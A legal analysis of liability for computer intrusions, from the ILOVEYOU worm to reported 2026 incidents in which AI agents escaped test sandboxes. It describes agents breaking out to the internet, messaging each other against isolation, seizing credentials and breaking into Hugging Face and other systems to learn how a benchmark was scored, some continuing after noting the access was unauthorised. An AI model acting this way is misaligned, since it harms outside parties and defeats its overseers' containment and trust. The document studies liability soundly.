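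Twenty years later, the Love Bug's creator admitted that he had released it on purpose. In the BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila* (2020), he says that he wrote it alone and that his mother hid his computer equipment. He could not afford internet access, so he sent an earlier version to people in the Philippines he met in chat rooms, to steal their passwords. In spring 2000 he made it mail itself to others, gave it a title that would tempt people anywhere, and sent it to someone in Singapore. He says he never expected it to reach Europe or the United States.

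Like Morris, De Guzman meant to get into strangers' computers and was surprised only by the scale. That surprise would have been a poor defence under American law.

Philippine investigators had to fall back on an older law, a 1998 act against the fraudulent use of "access devices" such as credit cards, account numbers and passwords, which carried up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in ‘Love Bug’ Case, Official Rules* reports that the justice department's chief state counsel, Elmer Bautista, advised that the act did not cover hacking, because a hacker's intention is "not to defraud but to destroy files". This reasoning fits ILOVEYOU badly, since the worm was written to steal passwords. His other point, that the act did not mention hacking, was stronger.

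Investigators nevertheless accused de Guzman of theft and of breaking the access devices law. In August 2000 the justice department dismissed all the charges, holding that the law did not apply to hacking and that the evidence of theft was inadequate.

By then the Philippines had a suitable law, the Electronic Commerce Act, but it could not apply to earlier acts. President Joseph Estrada had signed it on 14 June, less than six weeks after the worm appeared. Cutler (2000), in *Philippines / Cyber Law*, reports that the bill had been introduced in Congress four years before. Section 33, quoted in PNL Law's *Final Provisions (Part V)*, punishes hacking, including introducing viruses that corrupt, destroy or steal data, with a fine of at least 100,000 pesos. An author who keeps a virus to himself does not commit this offence.

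The Philippines' Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 went further. Its offence of misusing devices, as quoted by PNL Law, includes producing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for cybercrime, the same wording as the Budapest Convention. Another offence covers intentionally or recklessly damaging data without right, and expressly includes introducing or transmitting viruses. The Supreme Court upheld this second offence in *Disini v. Secretary of Justice*, and its text does not require the author to have intended access to anyone's computer. A tester in Manila who ran a worm despite suspecting that a stray cable connected his test machines to an outside network could therefore be guilty if the worm damaged a hospital's data, although he would not be guilty under § 1030(a)(5)(B) in the United States.

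## AI agents that break into systems during tests

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers. Robert Morris chose to release his worm, but no employee of these companies had told a model to attack anyone outside a test. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts, so the facts can be checked against each element of the hacking offences, though most of those facts come from companies with a lot to lose.

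### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers already used in a more restricted form, and a research model that the company never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution.

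OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on 21 July, that it had intentionally left off the safeguards that stop released models from helping with dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on a sandbox whose only outside connection was a service for installing software packages.

From 8 July, agents found ways out of the sandbox to the internet. They looked for anything that might help them pass ExploitGym, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 10 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other companies' services.

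Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to find out how ExploitGym was scored. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. The investigators' assignment did not cover OpenAI's response or the earlier incidents in training, so the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew comes only from the company.

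Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had identified the attacker. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about activity on OpenAI's own network. The next day, OpenAI staff connected that activity to the break-in and told Hugging Face. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

### The Australian government systems

In August, while reviewing its models' past behaviour, OpenAI discovered that they had entered Australian government websites in June. OpenAI apologised for the intrusions and its handling of them in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The models were looking up answers to questions about Australia for an internal evaluation, not taking a hacking test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

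One model reached non-public files connected with a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said that the files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it found no sign that the model had opened patient records. It told Australian officials on 10 September, and AFP's *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reports that the warning went to a public inbox. On 1 October OpenAI told the government of New South Wales that a model had also collected unpublished statistics from a parks agency's fire history service. That is a weaker example of hacking because the service was open to the public, though the model got more out of it than the agency had intended.

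### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs that ended in break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. The models were doing exercises in an environment owned by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic had given them its usual safety training but had left off the classifiers and monitoring that it applies to released models. The instructions told each model that everything around it was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open without either company knowing.

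In four runs, Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, took credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued. Another model, Mythos 5, published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the credentials it took there to get further in. The third, a research model, broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

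Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all its hacking tests that day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

Meta also blamed a misconfigured test when a model got onto the internet and hacked another company. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, identifies Irregular as the firm that managed that test too. Tucker reported in September that Google had recently made a similar disclosure.

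OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, whereas Anthropic's and Meta's went through an open connection. Anthropic counts this in its favour because its models did not try to escape. Legally, leaving the connection open looks more careless than trusting a barrier with an unknown flaw. But OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic seems to have had none about this connection.

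### Who accessed the computers

The simplest charge would be § 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA, which covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and obtains information. The agents obtained information without the victims' consent. But the offence applies to "whoever" accesses the computer. *Operational Agency* notes that federal law defines "whoever" to include companies as well as individuals. The definition does not list software.

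Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided in August 2026, as the first federal appeals court ruling on AI agents and the CFAA. Amazon complained that the AI assistant in Perplexity's browser, which shops on Amazon, entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. In March, a district judge had granted a preliminary injunction because a customer's permission was no substitute for Amazon's (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

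The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction because the user, not Perplexity, was probably the one accessing Amazon. Judge Milan D. Smith Jr. wrote the opinion (SCC Online, 2026). The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Smith reasoned that it "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on the user's direction and on Perplexity's instructions (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). According to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case.

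The ruling gives an AI laboratory little protection. Perplexity could point to a customer who had asked for toothpaste. In OpenAI's tests, only its own staff used the agents, and the attack on Hugging Face started from its own research systems. If the person using an agent is the one who accesses the site, then OpenAI accessed Hugging Face.

A laboratory could reply that its agents did operate independently, so the court's reason for treating the assistant as the user's tool does not apply and nobody accessed Hugging Face. A court would probably resist this argument, because the judges in Morris's case treated the machines his worm entered as machines he had accessed, even though he never chose them. Exempting programs that pick their own targets would also make cases involving the most dangerous programs the hardest to prosecute.

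The Anthropic cases are more complicated because a prosecutor would have to show whether Anthropic, Irregular, or both were using the agent. In all the cases, though, it looks like a prosecutor could establish the access element with some effort, but intent is much harder to establish.

### Whose intent counts

An American company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The company can be guilty even if the employee disobeyed it. In 1972 the Ninth Circuit upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction for the actions of a purchasing agent who had gone against company policy and his instructions.

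The most quoted remark about the Hugging Face attack is based on that rule. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing at the end of September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment "containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

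Ohm's comparison of the AI agents to employees is right about the conduct. If 700 employees had broken into Hugging Face to do better in a company test, OpenAI would very likely be guilty too, whatever its handbook said. But the comparison adds people whose guilty minds the law can attribute to the company, and the real case has no such person. Under a 2009 appeals court decision against Philip Morris, which Mondaq cites, a company's guilt depends on the intent of specific employees, and an AI agent is not an employee. Ohm's comparison is a good argument for changing the law, but it does not describe current law.

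Prosecutors might try three other ways of supplying the missing intent.

Under an old rule, a person who commits a crime through an innocent agent is guilty of that crime. A poisoner who has an unsuspecting waiter carry the glass is guilty of murder, and the waiter is innocent. The federal rule on wilfully causing a crime works in the same way, and it covers a user who orders an AI agent to hack somebody. An AI system fits the waiter's role very well because it can never be guilty. But the person behind the innocent agent must have the state of mind that the crime requires. The rule would let a court treat the AI agents' acts as OpenAI's, but it would not supply a criminal intent that the staff lacked.

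Wilful blindness is the second possibility. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that it could matter where a company deploys highly capable agents and deliberately avoids asking how they get their results. Under the test the Supreme Court set in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Anthropic never suspected that the connection was open, so its failure to check was carelessness at most. OpenAI's staff looked into the alarms they received. An email from a manager telling staff not to read the agents' logs, because of what might be in them, would suggest wilful blindness.

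The third approach is to add together what different employees knew. In 1987 the First Circuit upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals, treating the bank as knowing the sum of what its employees knew. Companies divide up their work, and the court did not want them to escape liability by dividing up their knowledge as well. OpenAI's technical report contains plenty to add up:

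- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service. They took it offline and spent two days repairing and restricting it.
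- On 7 July the hacking tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Under a collective knowledge approach, which attributes employees' combined knowledge to the company, OpenAI would still have known by 7 July that its agents had escaped to the internet and taken over part of the system meant to contain them.

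Knowing that a sandbox leaked is not the same as intending to break into Hugging Face. Courts are also more willing to combine what different employees know than what they intend, and the Philip Morris decision shows why. Facts that seem harmless to each of ten employees may be alarming when combined, but combining their innocent intentions does not produce a guilty one.

### Whether repeated incidents create knowledge

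Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could claim not to have known this might happen. He argued that after the second, third or fourth case, another one is "at a minimum knowing".

The Hugging Face attack had precedents. The day before disclosing it, OpenAI described a separate episode in which a model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the same model was among those that attacked Hugging Face, though OpenAI did not say when the earlier escape happened. Anthropic had also reported that its Mythos model got out of a sandbox during safety testing to email a researcher. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that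 METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results.

Such a record makes the next break-in foreseeable, which matters a great deal for negligence and recklessness, but knowledge requires practical certainty. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A company that has repaired the fault behind them can honestly believe that the next run will be safe. Kajunju's argument is stronger when a company restarts its agents without repairing a sandbox they have repeatedly escaped. OpenAI made repairs before it restarted its tests, but they held for only a day.

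The CFAA also requires the access to be intentional, not merely knowing. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". His view deserves weight because he spent years enforcing the law and is not a natural ally of the companies' lawyers.

Justice Department policy also supports this view, because it requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the conduct, the facts that made the access unauthorised. In the 2026 cases the companies found out afterwards. The agents were inside Hugging Face by 11 July, and OpenAI linked them to the intrusion on 20 July. It learned in August what its models had done in Australia in June. Anthropic's staff discovered in late July what had been happening since April. Under present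 law, Bailey has the stronger argument.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to monitor their tests more closely. This will prevent some break-ins, but it will also leave fewer companies able to say that nobody knew. If staff saw an agent enter a stranger's server and let the run finish, they would be doing so with full knowledge that the access was unauthorised.

### The recklessness argument

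Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think the CFAA may already be adequate, pointing to the offence of reckless damage in § 1030(a)(5)(B). They write that a prosecutor could argue that a company consciously disregards a known risk if it tells a very capable model to exploit software, deliberately switches off its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the outside.

This is a plausible account of recklessness, particularly for OpenAI after 5 July. The company would answer that it had repaired the package service, that the agents then used a flaw nobody knew about, and that it had switched off the safeguards to find out which ones the public needed. The last point matters because recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk. Measuring a model's hacking ability before release is a good reason to take some risk, but not a risk that a few more days' work would have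 removed.

The argument fails at an earlier step, because part (B) requires the access to be intentional. Cohen and his co-authors rely on *Morris* and on *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a federal court in Georgia allowed a claim over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car. Morris intended his worm to enter other people's computers, and Porsche intended its update to enter the car. Each was wrong only about what the software would do there. Nobody at OpenAI intended an agent to access Hugging Face's servers.

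The CFAA punishes intentional access *without authorisation*, so a mistake about whose machine it is normally defeats the charge. A prosecutor might reply that the staff wanted the agents to break into computers, and that the agents merely broke into the wrong ones. But the staff intended the agents to attack test machines that the company was entitled to attack. Similarly, a traveller who mistakes a stranger's identical suitcase for their own intends to take that suitcase, but doesn't intend to take somebody else's.

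Whether the agents caused damage is also open to dispute. Copying files does not clearly impair them, but the agents changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and created new processes on its systems. Techdirt argued in August that the lack of real damage sets these cases apart from the Morris worm.

The short-lived 1994 version of the offence did not mention access, so it would have fitted the facts better. Even under that version, prosecutors would have had to show that staff who started an agent inside a sandbox were knowingly transmitting the code that the agent later sent to Hugging Face.

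Cohen and his co-authors advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, along with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved the decision. This is sensible, and the record can show that staff took a justified risk. But it can also prove that they were aware of the risk, which is the first thing a prosecutor alleging recklessness must establish.

### Executive Order 14409 and the prosecutors

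President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Its fourth section, which Cohen and his co-authors quote, directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The section expressly includes using AI agents to unlawfully access data that somebody then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

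A president cannot create a crime by executive order, and this order covers only access that is already illegal. It therefore overstates the order's effect to conclude that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may face criminal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The law firm Alston & Bird reads the order as adding no new cause of action and leaving the scope of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) unchanged. The order's wording applies more naturally to a criminal who uses an agent than to a company whose agent entered a system it had not been sent to. The order may still affect which cases prosecutors look at first.

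Public statements by officials suggest little interest in charging the laboratories. At a congressional hearing in September, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, said the bureau should go after people who created such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That standard is narrower than the CFAA, which can apply to someone who built a tool for a good reason and later used it for a bad one. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said only that the department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke the criminal law.

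Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, was more open to a case. He told Tucker that the department has laws it can use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and that if a loose agent caused substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Techdirt quoted TechCrunch's more cynical prediction that the department might be more eager to bring charges if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company.

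When Tucker's article appeared on 24 September, the FBI had not announced an investigation into any of the incidents. No criminal charge seems to have become public by early December, and California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is civil.

### The British gap

A London laboratory that ran the same tests would probably have committed no offence under the Computer Misuse Act. Starting an agent could count as the act required for the basic hacking offence in section 1, but the staff would have intended access only to the test machines, which they had permission to attack.

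Section 3 looks more promising because it covers recklessness. It applies to an unauthorised act that impairs a computer, hinders access to data or makes data unreliable, where the person either intends that result or is reckless about it. The Act treats causing an act as doing it, so this element can be met even if an agent took the final step. But the person must also know that the act is unauthorised. Staff who start a test on their own company's machines know that they are allowed to, but they do not know about the agent's later acts on a stranger's server, and recklessness cannot replace that knowledge under section 3. The more serious offence in section 3ZA, causing or risking serious damage, has the same requirement.

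The same obstacle blocks part (B) of the American offence, though it arises differently there. In both countries, recklessness about the harm is enough, but the intrusion itself requires intent or knowledge.

Section 3A, on hacking tools, does not cover a laboratory that builds a model with no intention that it be used for crime. Supplying the model is a closer question, because the supplier need only believe that criminal use is likely. Suppose a laboratory's staff give its model to an outside testing firm, believing that the agent may well escape and break into other systems with no human hacker involved. If nobody has the state of mind that section 1 requires, the break-in is not a section 1 offence, and the staff do not believe that anyone will use the model to commit one. The law would then punish a supplier who expects criminals to use a model, but not one who expects the model to do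 the same damage by itself.

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies a gap in the law over whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm by hacking. The firm expects the next company to find it harder to plead ignorance. That is a fair prediction about blame, but foreseeability alone does not satisfy a statute that requires knowledge, so Parliament would have to act. A crime of reckless release would fit what OpenAI did in early July much better than what Anthropic did, since Anthropic's staff did not know of the risk. A crime of negligent release would cover both, as well as many small security firms that have misconfigured a test.

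### Inferring fault from how an agent was built

Some scholars would change how courts find fault rather than create new crimes. In *Operational Agency*, Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang propose that courts examine three features of an AI system after it has caused harm: how strongly it pursued a goal, as a proxy for intent; its ability to predict consequences, as a proxy for foresight; and its safety design, as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then map each party's contribution and divide the blame among the developer, anyone who had retrained the model, the company that deployed it and the user. The system's features would be evidence about the people who shaped it, and the system itself would not become a legal person.

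The Hugging Face attack is a good test of the idea because it is unusually well documented. On goals, OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents, then gave it tasks that may have been impossible. On foresight, one agent wrote that its access was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. On safety design, OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards, given many agents the same password for the package service, and let a test continue after an alarm.

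The third feature is the most useful, and courts hardly need a new theory to consider it, because a company's precautions and the warnings it had are ordinary evidence of negligence. The first two are weaker substitutes for a person's state of mind. Developers want persistence in an agent that writes software or books flights, so it is weak evidence that they wanted the agent to break the law. An agent's written doubts are even less help unless an employee read them in time. The OpenAI agents' reasoning shows that the danger was visible in the logs, but not that any employee saw it there before the attack.

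Mukherjee and Chang draw partly on corporate criminal law and describe their method as a way of tracing evidence, not as a replacement for the requirement of a guilty mind. But none of their five case studies is a prosecution for hacking. They begin with Roman law, under which a slave was not a legal person but the master was liable for the slave's business dealings, sometimes only up to the value of the fund he had entrusted to the slave. That liability did not require the master to share the slave's intentions. The proposal also seems strongest for deciding who pays. In a criminal trial under the CFAA, a jury that inferred a company's intent from its model's persistence would be finding beyond reasonable doubt that its employees wanted something that, on the evidence so far, surprised them.

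## Civil claims against developers of undeployed software

A company that loses data to an escaped AI agent can sue the laboratory that ran it. In a negligence claim, the company must prove that the laboratory failed to take reasonable care, but not that anyone there wanted the break-in or knew about it. The need to prove intent or knowledge makes the 2026 incidents so hard to prosecute.

A civil court can also judge a company as a whole, so it can find that a laboratory organised its tests badly even if every employee acted sensibly on what they had been told.

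American courts generally expect a person who creates a danger, even by an innocent mistake, to take reasonable steps to stop it from hurting anyone. A student who sees her worm escape and tells nobody may therefore have to pay for damage that a prompt warning would have prevented, even if her silence is not a crime.

Civil law offers less in other respects. A judgment against a student with no assets is worthless, and courts refuse to compensate some real losses, probably including much of what victims of the 2026 break-ins suffered.

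### Negligence after an escape

Legal scholars were applying negligence to harmful software long before AI agents existed. In *Computer Viruses and Civil Liability* (2004), Meiring de Villiers applied each element of a negligence claim to a virus infection. He focused mainly on businesses that carelessly pass a virus on, because the virus's author often cannot be found or has no money. A laboratory whose agent escapes is easier to sue, since it built the software, failed to contain it and can usually pay damages.

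Suppose a laboratory's agent breaks out of its sandbox and damages files on another company's servers, and the company sues in California. The company must first show that the laboratory owed it a duty of care. California law generally requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others, and its courts make exceptions only for strong policy reasons. The laboratory would argue that it had no dealings with the victim and that people are not normally responsible for what others do.

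The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected a similar argument in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Seven young offenders on a training exercise had slipped away from their guards at night, taken a yacht and damaged another. The judges held that the Home Office could owe a duty to the damaged yacht's owner, because boys escaping from an island were very likely to take a boat. The case against a laboratory is stronger, because the boys were legally responsible for their own acts and a software agent is not. But the judges confined the duty to owners whose property was near the place of escape. An escaped agent could reach property anywhere on the internet, so a court may worry about how many people could sue.

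The next element is breach. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test for it in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. De Villiers used this formula to decide how much protection against viruses a business should buy.

The Hand formula can be applied to sandboxes too. At the rate Anthropic found, about one break-in in 23,500 runs, a laboratory that planned another 100,000 runs under the same conditions should expect about four more. If each one cost its victim a hypothetical $200,000, the expected loss would be about $850,000, and it would clearly be negligent to skip a $50,000 inspection that would have found the open connection. Anthropic's lawyers would answer that before the review, nobody had reason to think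 P, the probability of a break-in, was more than tiny. But B, the burden of taking the precaution, was tiny as well, because testing whether a machine can reach the internet takes minutes.

The claim against OpenAI would concern different precautions. The company could have stopped the test after the alarm of 27 June, kept the hacking tests closed for longer than two days in July, or copied in the software packages beforehand and cut the outside connection. A jury would probably find the restart on 7 July the hardest decision to excuse.

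A victim may not know what went wrong inside a laboratory. The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without it. In *Virus Ex Machina* (2003), de Villiers proposed using the doctrine for computer viruses, arguing that an infection by a known virus is usually that kind of accident. A break-in by an agent that its operators believed had no internet access is arguably that kind too. The doctrine traditionally requires that the defendant alone controlled the thing that did the harm, which is hard to show where a developer and an outside testing firm shared the work. California relaxed that requirement in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient woke from an operation with an injured shoulder and the court called on all the staff who had handled him to explain their conduct.

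The claimant should have little trouble showing foreseeability if the laboratory was testing the agent's ability to hack, since a break-in is the harm to expect if such an agent escapes. Harm is harder to foresee when an agent is doing an ordinary task. Four nonprofits suing the main American developers allege that one AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and a laboratory testing research skills, for example, could plausibly argue that it had no reason to guard against that.

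Factual causation should also be simple, because the break-in would not have happened if the sandbox had contained the agent. The laboratory would then blame the agent's own decision and the victim's poor security. A later act normally breaks the chain of causation only if it is the act of an independent person or an extraordinary natural event, and the agent's decision is neither. In California, the victim's poor security reduces the damages but does not defeat the claim, so a company that a jury finds 30% to blame, perhaps for leaving a password exposed, recovers 70% of its loss.

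The chain of causation is easier to break if a thief steals the software and launches it himself, as a criminal might do with an unreleased model. De Villiers addressed this in *Free Radicals in Cyberspace* (2005), using the law professor Mark Grady's term "free radicals" for people whom the threat of a lawsuit does not deter, because they are hard to catch or have nothing to lose. Courts sometimes hold a more responsible person liable for giving them the opportunity to do harm. On that approach, the student who left her worm on a shared university drive could be liable for harm caused by the classmate who released it, and a laboratory that guarded a capable hacking agent badly would be in a worse position than she is.

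### Losses that are only financial

Even a claimant who proves all this may recover nothing, because courts usually refuse negligence claims for financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen cut a power cable and stopped a steel furnace for more than 14 hours. The factory recovered for the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit on that metal, but not for the profit on batches it could have made during the rest of the power cut.

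California's Supreme Court applied the rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A leak at a gas storage facility had forced thousands of people out of a Los Angeles suburb for months, and local businesses lost customers. The court denied the businesses damages because their property was unharmed and it saw no principled way to limit liability if it allowed claims for lost trade. It recognised an exception where the parties have a special relationship, such as when the defendant is working on a project meant to benefit the claimant. A laboratory has no such relationship with a stranger its agent attacks.

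Hugging Face's losses seem to be unrecoverable in court. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the platform's statement that the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Investigating an intrusion, replacing passwords and reassuring customers cost money, but nothing was physically broken. If an agent wipes files, the victim can argue that it damaged property, though courts disagree on whether data counts as property. In a 2014 dispute over whether a contractor could keep a customer's data until the customer paid its bill, the English Court of Appeal held that a database was not tangible property.

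The rule can have odd results. A patient injured because an agent stopped a hospital's computers could sue for the injury, while the hospital might recover nothing for a month of cancelled operations. There are good reasons not to make a careless person pay everybody who loses business, but they apply poorly to the company whose own servers the agent entered, since it is a single claimant and easy to identify.

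Victims can try to avoid the rule by bringing other claims. Trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, covers computers, but it requires intentional interference, and in California the claimant must also show that the computer was impaired in some way. Victims may also be able to sue under state computer trespass laws. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in 2024, Delta Air Lines sued under Georgia law, and in May 2025 a judge let its claims for gross negligence and computer trespass proceed. But CrowdStrike meant to send its update to Delta, whereas a laboratory that never deployed its software can say it never intended to reach the claimant's machines.

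### Strict liability for dangerous activities

For a few activities, such as blasting and storing explosives, American courts hold people liable for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody takes reasonable care. Keeping a wild animal carries similar liability, so the owner of an escaped tiger must pay for the harm it does even if he locked the cage.

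The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the fullest case for holding developers of advanced AI strictly liable, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that developers will take too many risks with other people's safety unless they bear the cost. Negligence makes them bear only part of it, because courts ask whether the defendant left out some identifiable precaution, such as a better sandbox. They rarely ask whether the company should have trained the model at all, given that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. Strict liability would make developers consider that question too. Weil would apply it to training as well as deploying advanced systems, so it would cover a model that was never released.

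Liability cannot deter a company from risking a harm much larger than everything it owns. According to the four nonprofits, Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might not be able to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Weil proposes charging for that risk in advance. When a system causes modest harm in an incident that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages based on the larger harm, which the developer could never have paid for. The attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of near miss he means. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or something close to it, so most states would have to change their law. Weil also recommends compulsory insurance.

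The main legal objection to strict liability appears in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a railway sued a chemical company after a tank car leaked a toxic liquid near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because careful maintenance of the car would have prevented the leak. When care is enough to prevent an accident, he reasoned, liability for negligence gives people sufficient reason to be careful. A laboratory would make the same argument about sandboxes. An agent on a machine with no outside connection cannot break into other systems, so on this view the 2026 escapes resulted from ordinary carelessness.

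The dispute therefore depends largely on whether care can make the activity safe. Precautions can mostly make hacking tests safe, so negligence seems adequate for them. Weil's argument is more persuasive for large training runs and for agents that need the internet to do their work, because a developer might take every known precaution and still be surprised.

Strict liability would also help Hugging Face less than it might seem, because the Restatement's rule covers only physical harm. The rule's exclusion of activities in common use is a smaller obstacle. More than a billion people use AI, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, just as most people use electricity but few run power stations. A court would probably judge common use by what the AI companies do.

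Critics also worry that developers would run fewer safety tests if each one exposed them to unlimited claims. This is a serious objection to strict liability that applies only to testing. The objection is much weaker if strict liability also applies after release, because a company that skipped tests would then have to pay for harm caused by defects it missed.

Under the English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), someone who brings a dangerous thing onto his land can be liable if it escapes, even without proof of carelessness. In that case, water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The courts now confine the rule to damage to land and rights over it, so it would not cover an attack on servers by software that escaped from a sandbox.

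### Product liability and unreleased models

People harmed by AI in the United States have recently relied on product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product without proof of negligence. The National Law Review lists several such suits, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal judge in 2025 allowed a claim over the suicide of a boy who had used the company's chatbot. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and operating their platforms and awarded $6 million.

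All these defendants had released their software to the public. Under the Restatement, product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a product, and a laboratory that runs an agent on its own machines has done neither. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was already on sale, but the harm came from OpenAI's own use of an unrestricted version, not from a customer's copy. A claim over that harm concerns the company's conduct and belongs in negligence.

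A claimant who got past this point would also need to have suffered a kind of harm that the law covers. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings because the state's product liability law requires physical injury. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, would expressly treat AI systems as products.

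EU Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under a 1985 directive. A manufacturer avoids liability under the new directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A model that never left the laboratory was not placed on the market.

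"Put into service" is slightly less clear. The Directive defines it as the first use in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity, of a product that has not already been placed on the market. A victim could argue that a company in Paris puts a model into service when it first runs it in a commercial laboratory. The phrase better fits a machine that a business builds for its own factory and operates there. Testing whether a model is fit for use seems to come before service, though no court has yet had to decide this.

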